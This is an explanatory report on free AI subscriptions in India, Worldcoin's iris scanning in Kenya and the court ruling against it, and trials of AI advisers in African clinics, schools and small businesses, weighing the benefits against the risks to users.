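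Phone companies had their own reasons to take part. Inc42's *Airtel Rethinks Its Power Play With Perplexity Deal* describes the offer as a cheap way for Airtel to keep customers, while Perplexity got access to a huge market. Jio tied its offer more closely to the phone plan, so customers who drop unlimited 5G also lose AI Pro.

Perplexity may also have wanted to impress investors. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the policy publication MediaNama, told Rest of World that new users would help the company stay competitive and raise more money, and that its valuation had risen after the Indian launch. Users recruited to impress investors are worth less to the company once it has raised the money. Asplund's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork*, from the research firm Sacra, reports that Perplexity has since given up advertising and the mass consumer market to focus on professional users. Sacra puts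 Perplexity's annual revenue at $500 million. At July's rate, the company's Indian app would contribute less than 0.5 per cent of that.

### What happens to the chats

OpenAI's terms depend on the plan:

| ChatGPT plan | Adverts in India | Does OpenAI train on chats? |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Go | Yes | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Plus and Pro | No | Yes, unless the user opts out |
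| Business and Enterprise | No | No, unless the customer opts in |

ChatGPT Go gives subscribers more use than the free plan but no more privacy. Plus removes the adverts, but only the business plans exclude users' data from training by default. The default matters because many people never open their settings. Users can opt out at any time through the data controls, but they can't take back what a model has already learned, just as the Kenyans who recorded their speech can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

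A separate setting controls whether adverts are personalised. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses adverts based on the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, signals from the rest of the user's ChatGPT activity. Users who turn personalisation off still see adverts that match the current chat. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* adds that OpenAI still uses these users' general location and device type.

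OpenAI says that advertisers never see chats, memories or personal details, and receive only totals such as views and clicks. This is much better than the practice of the Kenyan loan apps that messaged borrowers' relatives. OpenAI itself still knows a good deal about its users, who become, in Heeks's terms, legible to the company but not to advertisers. The Decoder reported that when adverts began in the United States, free users could refuse them in exchange for fewer messages a day. People who couldn't afford Plus therefore had to accept a lower message limit to avoid adverts.

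Terms also vary by region. In August 2026, OpenAI announced adverts for India and 31 European countries, but it did not initially offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. In its terms for the Gemini API, which developers use to build on its models, Google has reserved the right to improve its products with what free users send, but not with what paying customers send. It has given free users in Europe the same terms as paying customers.

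European data-protection law is the likely reason for both. The difference undermines one defence of the Indian terms, that a company can't afford to offer a free service without the data, because Google has done so in Europe. Google may be able to do this only because users elsewhere supply the data, in which case Indian students' data helps it afford privacy for European students.

### Free Basics and Jio

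Indians had argued about free digital services before, when Facebook launched Free Basics in India and other developing countries in 2015. The service let people use a limited set of websites and services, including Facebook, without paying for mobile data. Supporters thought that some internet was better than none. Activists called Facebook a private gatekeeper and complained that Free Basics offered little local content, supported local languages poorly and collected its users' data. In 2017 Global Voices tested it in six countries, including Kenya, Ghana and Pakistan, and found much the same faults.

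In February 2016, India's telecoms regulator ended Free Basics in the country by barring phone companies from charging different prices for data depending on the content. The free AI offers don't seem to break that rule, since a megabyte costs an Airtel customer the same whether it comes from Perplexity or a competitor. Users also have access to the whole internet, which Free Basics did not give them.

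The worry about gatekeepers still applies in another form. A web search gives people a list of pages to choose from, while an assistant reads the pages and writes a single answer. If a phone company offers one assistant to 360 million people, that assistant has a lot of influence over which sources their information comes from. But people can install a different assistant in a minute, and many have already done so.

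Jio itself is a more encouraging precedent. Later in 2016 it gave every subscriber unlimited 4G data, calls and texts for nearly six months, without choosing which sites they could visit, and signed up 50 million people in just over two months. Several smaller operators merged or closed in the price war that followed, and Jio became the largest network, but mobile data in India is still among the cheapest in the world. A free offer can drive out weaker companies without harming customers if strong competitors remain to keep prices down.

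### Whether people are free to leave

The case for the offers is strong. Millions of people got better tools than they would have paid for. Three large companies were competing for these users at once, and anyone who disliked a service could cancel it.

Some beneficiaries would have paid, though. The number of paying ChatGPT subscribers in India more than doubled in the first month after Go went on sale, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Offers Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Access in India Starting November 4*. The free year saved people who would have paid 4,788 rupees but did not widen their access. The offers also favoured people who were already fairly well connected. Jio began with young adults on 5G plans, and a Santali-speaking farmer with a basic phone got nothing from any of the offers.

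The evidence on competition is encouraging. In the first week of the Airtel offer, Perplexity's downloads rose from about 11,200 a day to nearly 223,000, while downloads of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed roughly flat, according to Appfigures. People therefore seem to have added Perplexity without giving up its rivals. Perplexity's downloads fell by more than 90% after the offer closed, which suggests that users were not locked in. By then, two other companies also offered free subscriptions, and this probably made it easier to drop Perplexity.

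None of these figures tracks individual users, so they can't show how many switched assistants or what they lost by switching. Switching may get harder with time, because the longer memory in Go makes ChatGPT more useful to someone who has told it about their job and family, and a new assistant starts without that knowledge. A user who switches after a few weeks loses little, but the loss could be considerable after five years.

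The terms of a free offer can also discourage people. On free promotions of its more expensive Plus plan, OpenAI warns that access may end as soon as the user cancels. If a company applies such a rule, a cautious person who cancels early loses the rest of the free period, while one who waits risks forgetting to cancel and being charged. Tarun Pathak of Counterpoint Research told Business Today that many Indians are wary of giving card details for this reason. An offer that lapses unless the user renews would remove the problem, but the company would lose the revenue from people who forget to cancel.

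The effect on Indian AI companies is harder to judge. A start-up that wants to sell a consumer assistant has to compete with three free ones, whose owners can afford losses for years. Karthik Nachiappan, of the National University of Singapore, told Rest of World that the dominance of Western models could delay India's plan to build its own technology and affect domestic innovation. His claim is a forecast, and it is hard to find evidence that any particular Indian company has lost customers to the free offers.

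The free subscriptions don't include API use, which OpenAI bills separately. A company such as Sarvam can therefore still compete for the banks and government offices that build services in Indian languages, but it would find it harder to persuade students to pay for a chatbot. Open-weight models reduce the cost of developing one, but Indian firms would still lack access to a customer base like Airtel's 360 million.

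India also has more bargaining power than most of the places in the earlier cases. It had over 100 million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026, making it OpenAI's second-largest market, and its regulator has stopped one large American company's free offer. Three companies are competing for its users, which a country with two million phone users could not expect.

### The five questions

1. **Is the person better off than if left out?** Probably, for people who used the extra features and either cancelled in time or wanted to stay. The gain over the ordinary free plans may be modest, and nobody has measured it. People who forgot to cancel are paying for something they may not use.

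2. **Who takes most of the gain?** In money, users have probably done better than the companies so far, since they paid nothing and few of Perplexity's have started to pay. The companies have gained users, chats and an audience for adverts. Airtel and Jio have gained a reason for customers to stay.

3. **What does leaving cost?** Very little at present, because rival assistants are free. Some people who tried to leave ChatGPT Go even got a discount. Jio customers who want to keep AI Pro have to keep an unlimited 5G plan, and the loss of an assistant's memory may matter more as the years pass.

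4. **Who can change the terms?** The AI companies can, and did so during the free year. Perplexity demanded a card and OpenAI added adverts. Users' main protection is that they can switch. The telecoms regulator has intervened before, but its 2016 rule covers the price of data and not the terms of an assistant.

5. **Who bears the cost of failure?** The companies lose the cost of serving people who never pay. Users bear the unwanted charges, and also the disruption if a provider loses interest in India, as Perplexity may be doing. In Kenya, another company gave people cryptocurrency for something they can't cancel or replace, a scan of their irises.

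## Iris scans for cryptocurrency in Kenya

World, which launched as Worldcoin, issues a digital ID to people who let it photograph their irises. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the project, and Tools for Humanity runs it from San Francisco and Berlin. When it opened to the Kenyan public in July 2023, it offered each person who signed up 25 tokens of its cryptocurrency. *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities* (Mureithi, 2024) values the tokens at about 7,000 shillings ($54), and other estimates run from $45 to $60. The minimum wage for an unskilled worker in Nairobi was then about 15,200 shillings a month, so the tokens were worth nearly half a month's minimum wage.

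The company says it wants a "reliable solution for distinguishing humans from AI online". A capable AI system can write, talk and open accounts much as a person does, so one fraudster can pose as thousands of people. If each living person could get only one ID, a website could limit everyone to one account or one vote without asking for names. The company also hopes to use the ID eventually to distribute a universal basic income. By October 2026 the company was selling proof of humanity to banks and for use with AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

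### From an eye to a code

The scanner, called the Orb, photographs a person's face and eyes and turns the pattern of the irises into an "iris code". The system then compares the code with those of everyone already registered, and issues an ID if it finds no match. The company therefore has to keep some data from each scan, because otherwise it could not stop the same person from registering twice.

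In 2023, people could let the company store their images in encrypted form or have the Orb delete them, though those who chose deletion might have to come back for another scan, according to The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system*. The company dropped the storage option in March 2024. Under Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025), the Orb sends the encrypted images to the person's own phone and deletes its copy within seconds.

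The company now protects the code by splitting it into shares. To hide the number 20, for example, a program could pick 13 and 45 at random and make the third share −38. The three shares add up to 20, but a single share does not reveal the number, and the holders can calculate with it together without seeing it. A company statement in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* describes three outside organisations that compare codes jointly without any of them being able to read a code.

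### Consent to training

Tools for Humanity asked people to let it train its systems on their images. In 2022 it told Kenya's data protection regulator that the first stage of the project was a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". The High Court's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (Kenya Law, 2025) records the regulator's description of the consent form. The form asked for a single consent, so people could not accept one use and refuse another. The consent covered the comparison of their codes, the training of AI models on their iris images, the training of staff, and the transfer of their data to Germany, the United States, India and other countries.

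Tools for Humanity says in a privacy notice for its data collection campaigns that its neural networks need images from a "diverse population" for the ID to work for everyone. It also says that people who contribute can have their data deleted. It is unclear how many Kenyans' images the company used for this purpose.

### Queues, stop orders and a deletion notice

The company began scanning Kenyans in 2021, and Mureithi reports that the regulator found out the next year, when BuzzFeed asked about it. In June 2022 the regulator told the company to restrict its use of Kenyans' data for 60 days, or until it gave a clear lawful basis. On 14 September the company's lawyers replied by email that it would carry on. The judge later called this "utter defiance", although the 60 days had run out before the lawyers replied. The regulator acted inconsistently, registering the company's German arm the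 day after the email and its American arm the following April.

The company had less excuse for ignoring the next order. On 30 May 2023 the regulator told both arms to stop collecting biometric data immediately, but the company still launched to the public in July. Thousands of people went to Nairobi's main conference centre to be scanned, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*. The government suspended the project on 2 August. According to press reports at the time, about 350,000 Kenyans had registered.

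In September the regulator cancelled both registrations. A parliamentary committee reported that Tools for Humanity had broken laws on data protection, consumer protection and computer misuse, and appeared to have exploited a weak legal framework. The data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told the committee that her office could investigate but not make arrests. In June 2024 the public prosecutor closed the criminal case, and the company said it would return.

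The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, had meanwhile gone to court with four other organisations. On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled for them and gave the company seven days to destroy the data under the regulator's supervision. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the ruling. The order covered only the biometric data, so any model trained on the images could stay in use.

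### What the judge held about payment

The project would have been unlawful even if the company had not paid participants. The company did not adequately assess the privacy risks, it sent data abroad without showing that safeguards existed, and it used the Orb without the approval that Kenya requires for communications equipment. Several of the entities involved had never registered.

Aburili held that people had not given free, specific or informed consent. She thought the tokens could be an "irresistible incentive" for vulnerable people, and called the scheme an attempt to get round data protection law by "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". She also relied on investigators' findings that some staff had installed the app for people and accepted the terms on their behalf. Operators earned a fee for each person they enrolled, so they had the same reason to hurry people through as the loan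 officers on commission in Andhra Pradesh.

Her reasoning on payment is weaker. She wrote that people might feel they had to agree to the scan to get the reward, but that is true of any paid exchange, including the payments for voice recordings in Kenya. The regulations list circumstances in which consent is not free, such as bundled purposes or a penalty for withdrawing, but they do not include payment. The evidence about staff is much stronger, because a person has not consented if a staff member accepted the terms for them, regardless of payment.

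### The company's reply

Tools for Humanity told the court that people had joined voluntarily and with informed consent, and that nobody had exchanged ordinary currency for data. It submitted a risk assessment in June 2022 and updated it later. It said its system collects as little data as possible and lets people prove that they are registered without revealing who they are. Its Kenyan marketing partner added that users could withdraw consent and delete their data.

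*Advertencia* (2026), from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), reproduces a January 2026 letter in which the company listed what it had changed since. It said it had published the Orb's hardware design for outsiders to inspect, given users custody of their own images and begun splitting the codes, so that it no longer stored sensitive data. Users have also been able to cancel their IDs since 2024.

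These changes are substantial, because the company no longer offers to store eye images centrally, and a leak of those images would be much more dangerous than a leak of split codes. But the changes came too late for the Kenyans who registered in 2023, and they did not fully persuade the Spanish agency. It warned that an iris code may still be biometric data, because its purpose is to single out one person. It also doubted that users had full control of images they could reach only through the company's app. The agency was warning of possible violations and did not find that the company had broken the law.

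The point about ordinary currency is weak, since Kenya is a world leader in person-to-person cryptocurrency trading and people came because they expected 7,000 shillings. The best argument for the company is that this money was worth a lot to them. If all 350,000 people received the full 25 tokens, together they got about 2.45 billion shillings, or $17.5 million at $50 each. The speakers in the Kenyan speech project got about $10 each.

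### Payment without scanning, or scanning without payment

Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, took a narrower approach than Kenya's court. In January 2025 it barred the company from offering any payment for scans but did not ban the scans themselves. The company then proposed moving the token offer into a separate app and releasing the money gradually. It also proposed replacing consent with fraud prevention as its legal basis. ANPD's *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD* (2025) rejects both proposals, the first because people would still receive money for their data.

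The company next proposed paying people only when friends they had invited were scanned. The regulator's technical staff thought this complied with the order, but ANPD's *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (2025), a director's opinion, disagrees because new scans would still trigger every payment. The board upheld the ban in August 2025. In Spain the company planned to offer subscriptions and other benefits in place of tokens.

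### Whether a large payment makes consent unfree

The ANPD objects to paying people for scans because financial need can impair their judgement. One director, Miriam Wimmer, argued that the money may be a person's only reason for agreeing, so they give little thought to the scan's purpose or future risks, and that this effect grows with economic pressure. The scanning sites in Brazil were concentrated in poorer areas. The same payment is much harder to refuse for someone who earns that amount in half a month than for someone who would spend it on a restaurant meal. Unlike a password, an iris also can't be changed after a leak.

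On the other hand, poor people accept hard and dangerous jobs because they need the money, and their contracts are still treated as valid. The fruit pickers of Ceres had almost no alternative, but cancelling their wages would not have helped them. A rule that discounts consent given out of need takes an option away from the people who have the fewest. Brazil's rule also oddly allows the company to scan poor people as long as it pays them nothing.

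Criticism of the payments for iris scans mixes up two complaints. One is that the payment was so high that it clouded people's judgement, which calls for paying less. The other, which concerns adverse incorporation, is that the company used people's poverty to buy something valuable cheaply. Paying more addresses this second problem, and banning payment makes it worse for anyone who is scanned anyway.

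Researchers could test whether the payment clouded people's judgement. A company could explain the uses in plain language, ask separately about training, pay the same whatever the answer, and make people wait a day before the scan. If most of them came back, it would be hard to call the money irresistible. Nobody seems to have tried this. Surveys asking registered Kenyans whether they regretted the scan are also hard to find, although researchers have asked borrowers in Nigeria a similar question. On the available evidence, consent in Kenya failed mainly because of the bundled form, the commissions and the staff who clicked "accept" for other people. The size of the payment probably made all three easier to get away with.

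### Faces collected to make systems fairer

Evidence supports the company's case for diverse training data. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in up to 35% of cases, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. A system that fails on dark skin can lock people out of a phone or a bank account. In two earlier efforts to fix this problem, the data collection went wrong even though the aim was fair.

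In 2018 CloudWalk, a Chinese face-recognition company, signed an agreement with Zimbabwe's government for a national face-recognition programme. According to Chinese press reports and an article by Amy Hawkins in *Foreign Policy* that year, the company would also gain access to images of African faces, which would help its software recognise people with darker skin. The agreement is well documented, but public evidence that Zimbabwe sent the images, or that CloudWalk trained on them, is hard to find. Under such a deal, citizens would have been neither paid nor given a choice, and Zimbabwe had no general data protection law until 2021.

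In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors working for Google had scanned the faces of people with darker skin in several American cities in exchange for $5 gift cards. Former contractors, speaking anonymously, said managers had sent them to scan homeless people in Atlanta and encouraged them to describe the scan as a game. Google confirmed that it had collected faces to make its phones' face unlock work across skin tones. It said the alleged deception would have broken its rules, and it suspended the work. Google does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation, so the contractors' accounts are the only basis for the claim that homeless people were targeted. If those accounts are accurate, the project paid people a tenth of what World did and involved worse deception, which suggests that the size of a payment is a poor guide to whether consent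 is sound.

### The five questions

1. **Is the person better off than if left out?** In the short run most registered Kenyans probably are, since they got tokens worth about 7,000 shillings and the regulator has confirmed the deletion of their data. They gave up control of their biometric data for more than two years, and nobody has measured what that cost them.

2. **Who takes most of the gain?** It is too early to say. An ID of this kind becomes more valuable as more people hold it, and investors put in $52.5 million in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). Early users may share in this if they kept their tokens and the price rises.

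3. **What does leaving cost?** Little at present, because users can cancel the ID and few services require it. That could change if banks come to expect it, as happened with Aadhaar, which also began as voluntary.

4. **Who can change the terms?** The regulator and the courts could, but it took three years from the regulator's first letter to the judgment. Only individuals can complain to the regulator under Kenya's data law, so the five organisations had to go to court instead. The company rewrote its own storage rules when it chose to.

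5. **Who bears the cost of failure?** The person scanned does, because nobody can issue them new irises. The company lost its registrations and its access to Kenya for a time. An AI adviser in a clinic needs no such scan, but when its advice is wrong the patient can pay with their health.

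## AI advisers for clinics, pupils and small firms in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

Kenya has few doctors, so clinical officers provide much of its primary care. They study for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns and then treat everything from coughs to chest pain, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has given its clinical officers software that checks their work.

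The software, AI Consult, runs inside the clinics' electronic records. When a clinician finishes typing in a key field, such as the diagnosis, the program sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. It also sends instructions that summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines and describe Penda's clinics. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician can open or ignore, or red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician still makes every decision. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and credits the tool with helping her catch the problem, which a specialist confirmed was a heart defect.

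### Fewer errors, but no clear gain for patients

Between January and April 2025, Penda switched the tool on for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. A panel of 108 doctors, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits. After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, so most errors remained. Judging by these figures, the panel found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half.

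The doctors were rating notes, however, and the tool encourages clinicians to write more. A fuller note may earn a better rating even if the patient gets the same care. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis.

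Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients' health instead. From April to July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics and again decided at random which clinicians would have the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the research. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a patient coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

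Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The margin of error ran from a 45% fall in the odds to an 8% rise, so the trial can't show that patients benefited. A small benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely. Detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

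The trial did confirm that the tool improved clinicians' notes. Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. They also judged about 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 US cents less on antibiotics, while the model cost four cents a patient.

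Notes can improve while recovery stays the same. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Some errors, such as overlooked high blood pressure, cause harm over years, which a 14-day trial would miss. The tool may also have improved the paperwork more than the care.

Clinicians also often disregarded the advice. They followed it fully in only a fifth of the red alerts the panel reviewed and ignored it entirely in nearly a quarter. During the earlier study, Penda's managers had coached clinicians and shown each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The trial added no such incentives.

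This coaching makes clinicians legible to their employer, in Heeks's sense, because managers can see whose decisions the model flags. Penda used the figures mainly to teach. A harsher employer could punish clinicians for overruling the model, which would push them to follow even the 4% of alerts that are wrong.

Penda was also an unusually good place to try such a tool because it had years of experience with electronic records and regular clinical audits. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that poorer clinics might benefit more because they have more errors to correct, but these clinics might benefit less if nobody there has time to coach staff or repair the software.

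### Pupils who were already ahead gained most

The evidence from schools is more favourable. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school English programme that World Bank researchers tested in mid-2024 in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, the capital of Edo State in southern Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft's free Copilot assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher started each session with a prompt that told the model to act as a tutor instead of simply giving answers, then walked round the room to keep pupils on task.

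Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in maths lessons. The feature mostly replies to pupils with questions and hints.

| | Edo State, Nigeria | Port Loko, Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils at the start | 1,328 | 1,763 |
| AI sessions | Twelve 90-minute sessions after school | Half of normal maths lessons for eight weeks |
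| Comparison group | No extra sessions | The same number of lessons, without AI |
| Average gain | 0.31 standard deviations | 0.26 standard deviations |
| Who gained most | Pupils with better marks and better-off families | Pupils who were already good at maths |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra learning, and De Simone and colleagues equate the gain in their own study to between 1.5 and 2 years. These conversions look large partly because pupils in many poor countries learn little in an ordinary year, about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations on the World Bank team's figures.

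The Edo trial has three weaknesses. Pupils in the programme got up to 18 more hours of supervised English than the comparison group, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra time. Half the comparison group and more than a third of the programme group missed the final test, although the gain stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this. Without the largest school, the gain drops to 0.16. But the programme group also did better in the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's material, so they had learned more than how to pass the researchers' test.

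The Sierra Leone trial avoids the problem of extra time, because Gemini replaced ordinary lessons and teachers in both groups had the same training. Google was testing its own product but hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

Neither team found that weaker pupils were harmed. In Sierra Leone, though, pupils who started ahead gained more, by about 0.195 for each standard deviation. On that pattern, a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below it would gain about 0.06. In Edo, some pupils from poorer homes had rarely used a computer. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills hold back pupils who start behind, and do not expect better models alone to solve this.

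### Why weaker firms did worse

Weak businesses may have lost money by using AI, whereas weak pupils gained a little from it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) gave a random half of a group of Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 assistant that they could question through WhatsApp. The other half received business-training guides from the International Labour Organization. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, the group had 640 owners, whose businesses ranged from farms to internet cafés. The researchers tracked revenue and profit for about two and a half months.

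On average, the assistant made no significant difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly ended up nearly 10% worse off than similar owners without it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Microcredit in Hyderabad had similarly uneven effects, although the typical small business there was mostly unaffected.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, which mixed generic tips with ideas suited to the particular business. Weaker owners were more likely to act on the generic tips, especially to cut prices and spend more on advertising, while stronger owners tended to pick the tailored ideas.

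Cutting prices is risky for a business with thin margins. If a kiosk buys sodas at 40 shillings and sells 100 a day at 50, it makes a daily profit of 1,000 shillings. Cutting the price to 45 halves the profit on each soda, so the kiosk has to sell 200 a day to make the same money. A small kiosk on a quiet street may never find the extra customers. An experienced owner would probably see this, but advice to cut prices sounds sensible to someone who doesn't.

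This explanation is plausible but not settled. Otis and colleagues concluded in a February 2024 draft that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks, but changed their minds after further analysis. The trial did not randomly assign which advice people followed. The comparison group had training guides, so part of the gap may come from the guides helping weaker owners. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model might prompt owners for their margins before suggesting a lower price.

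David Holtz, the Columbia researcher, thinks that the assistant needs to come with human expertise and that adding coaches may help. Once developed, the assistant costs a few dollars a person, but coaches would cost much more. Managers who judged the programme by its number of users or average profits would see no reason to pay for them.

Nobody seems to have profited from the weaker owners' losses, so this case does not fit Heeks's definition of adverse digital incorporation, although the risk of bad advice did fall on the people least able to bear it.

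### When the tool is taken away

A tool that helps people while they have it can still leave them dependent on it. In the best-known test of this, Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practise maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutor version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or their textbooks. In practice sessions, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with the tutor version scored 127% higher. All of them then sat an exam without AI. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the textbook group, while those who had used the tutor version did about as well as that group.

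The ordinary chatbot would have looked like a success if only the practice sessions had been measured. The tutor version removed most of the harm, but pupils who had it learned no more than they would have from their textbooks. Omorogbe Uyiosa, a pupil in the Edo programme, told the World Bank that AI "can be anything you want it to be, depending on the prompt", so a pupil who wants to finish the homework quickly will tend to ask it for answers.

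More recent evidence from the United States is milder. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates at Middlebury College study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some of them with AI. All the students then took tests without AI, immediately and again a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher both times, though the gain was smaller on the second test. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them. Motivated students may have been more likely to use AI as a tutor, so this difference may not be due entirely to how they used it.

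The Edo results are also somewhat reassuring. Pupils took the final test on paper, so what they had learned did not disappear as soon as they logged off. But it is hard to find a study from a poorer country that retested people months after they lost an AI tool.

Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on AI could erode clinicians' skills, citing a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced the aid, doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in about 22% of examinations done without it. The study had no randomised comparison, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall.

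Penda's clinicians appear to have learned from their tool. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the model's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. This suggests that clinicians began to avoid common mistakes before the model flagged them. But they still had the tool and knew it would check their work, so the result doesn't show how they would perform without it.

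Penda could find out easily, because its software can run in a "shadow mode" that records alerts without showing them. It could hide the alerts from some experienced users for a few months and count how many of their visits would have triggered one. A similar test may already have happened by accident, because the second trial began four days after the first study ended, with a new random assignment. Some clinicians who had used the tool for 11 weeks therefore probably lost it. If they kept what they had learned, the second trial would also have understated the tool's benefit. It would be valuable to compare these clinicians with colleagues who had never had the tool, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

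Clinics can become dependent on AI even if individual clinicians do not. Penda's earlier reminder system, which used fixed rules rather than AI, helped to raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to more than 90%. It covered only certain conditions, but it gives Penda something to fall back on. A clinic that let such a system lapse, or cut its audits because the AI was checking everything, would be worse off if it lost the AI than if it had never had it, as the trader in the earlier example was after the wholesaler closed.

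### Horizon1000

The risk is greatest where a donor pays for the tool. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a programme for primary care clinics in Africa. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000*, they are committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. GeekWire lists the planned uses as patient intake, triage, follow-up, referrals and medical information in local languages. The partners say the tools will support health workers, not replace them.

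Both partners are contributing to the $50 million, which GeekWire reports as a maximum. It combines cash with OpenAI's own products and staff time, and a public breakdown is hard to find. OpenAI's share could cost it much less than its face value, as with the subscriptions it gave away in India.

Spread over 1,000 clinics, the money comes to at most $50,000 each. Little of that would go on the model. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so at four cents a patient the model costs it about $16,000 a year, or $1,000 a clinic. A thousand clinics of the same size would pay about $1 million a year. Computers, power, internet connections, electronic records and training are likely to cost far more. A health ministry that wanted to keep the tools after 2028 could probably afford the model, but might struggle to replace broken tablets and pay the people who keep the system running.

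OpenAI is supplying technology, so the clinics will probably use its models. The contract terms are unpublished, so it is harder to establish what they say about this, where patients' data will go and who will pay after 2028. The nearest guide is Penda, which buys access to OpenAI's model under an enterprise licence and removes names, contact details and identity numbers before sending notes. Clinicians still sometimes type a name into the free text, and Penda's staff found possible identifiers in about five of every 10,000 notes. At that rate, 400,000 visits a year would produce roughly 200 notes that a filter would have to catch. In a small village, a patient's age and illness might identify them even without a name.

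Penda's set-up also offers some protection against dependence on one supplier. AI Consult uses a general model with public written instructions, not one specially trained for Penda, so another company's model could replace it. Switching would still take work, because Penda spent weeks adjusting the tool to avoid showing clinicians too many red alerts, and a new model might need similar adjustment. Rwanda would be in a stronger position if it had the right to change models, and owned the instructions and the records, before its clinics came to rely on the tools.

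Officials have good reasons to accept such offers. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD's mostly rich member countries, and training more takes years. Bill Gates gave the same reason for the programme, according to Cyprus Mail's *Gates and OpenAI team up for AI health push in African countries* (2026). Rwanda's government was already interested, having set up its own AI health hub in Kigali the year before. Deborah Barasa, then Kenya's health secretary, welcomed the Penda trial because AI could narrow gaps in underserved regions, and said the results would guide how Kenya adopts AI, according to GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa exploring LLMs’ potential*. Conrad Sackey, Sierra Leone's education minister, likewise stressed the need to study innovations rigorously, in a statement quoted in Ghahramani's *Measuring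 the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026).

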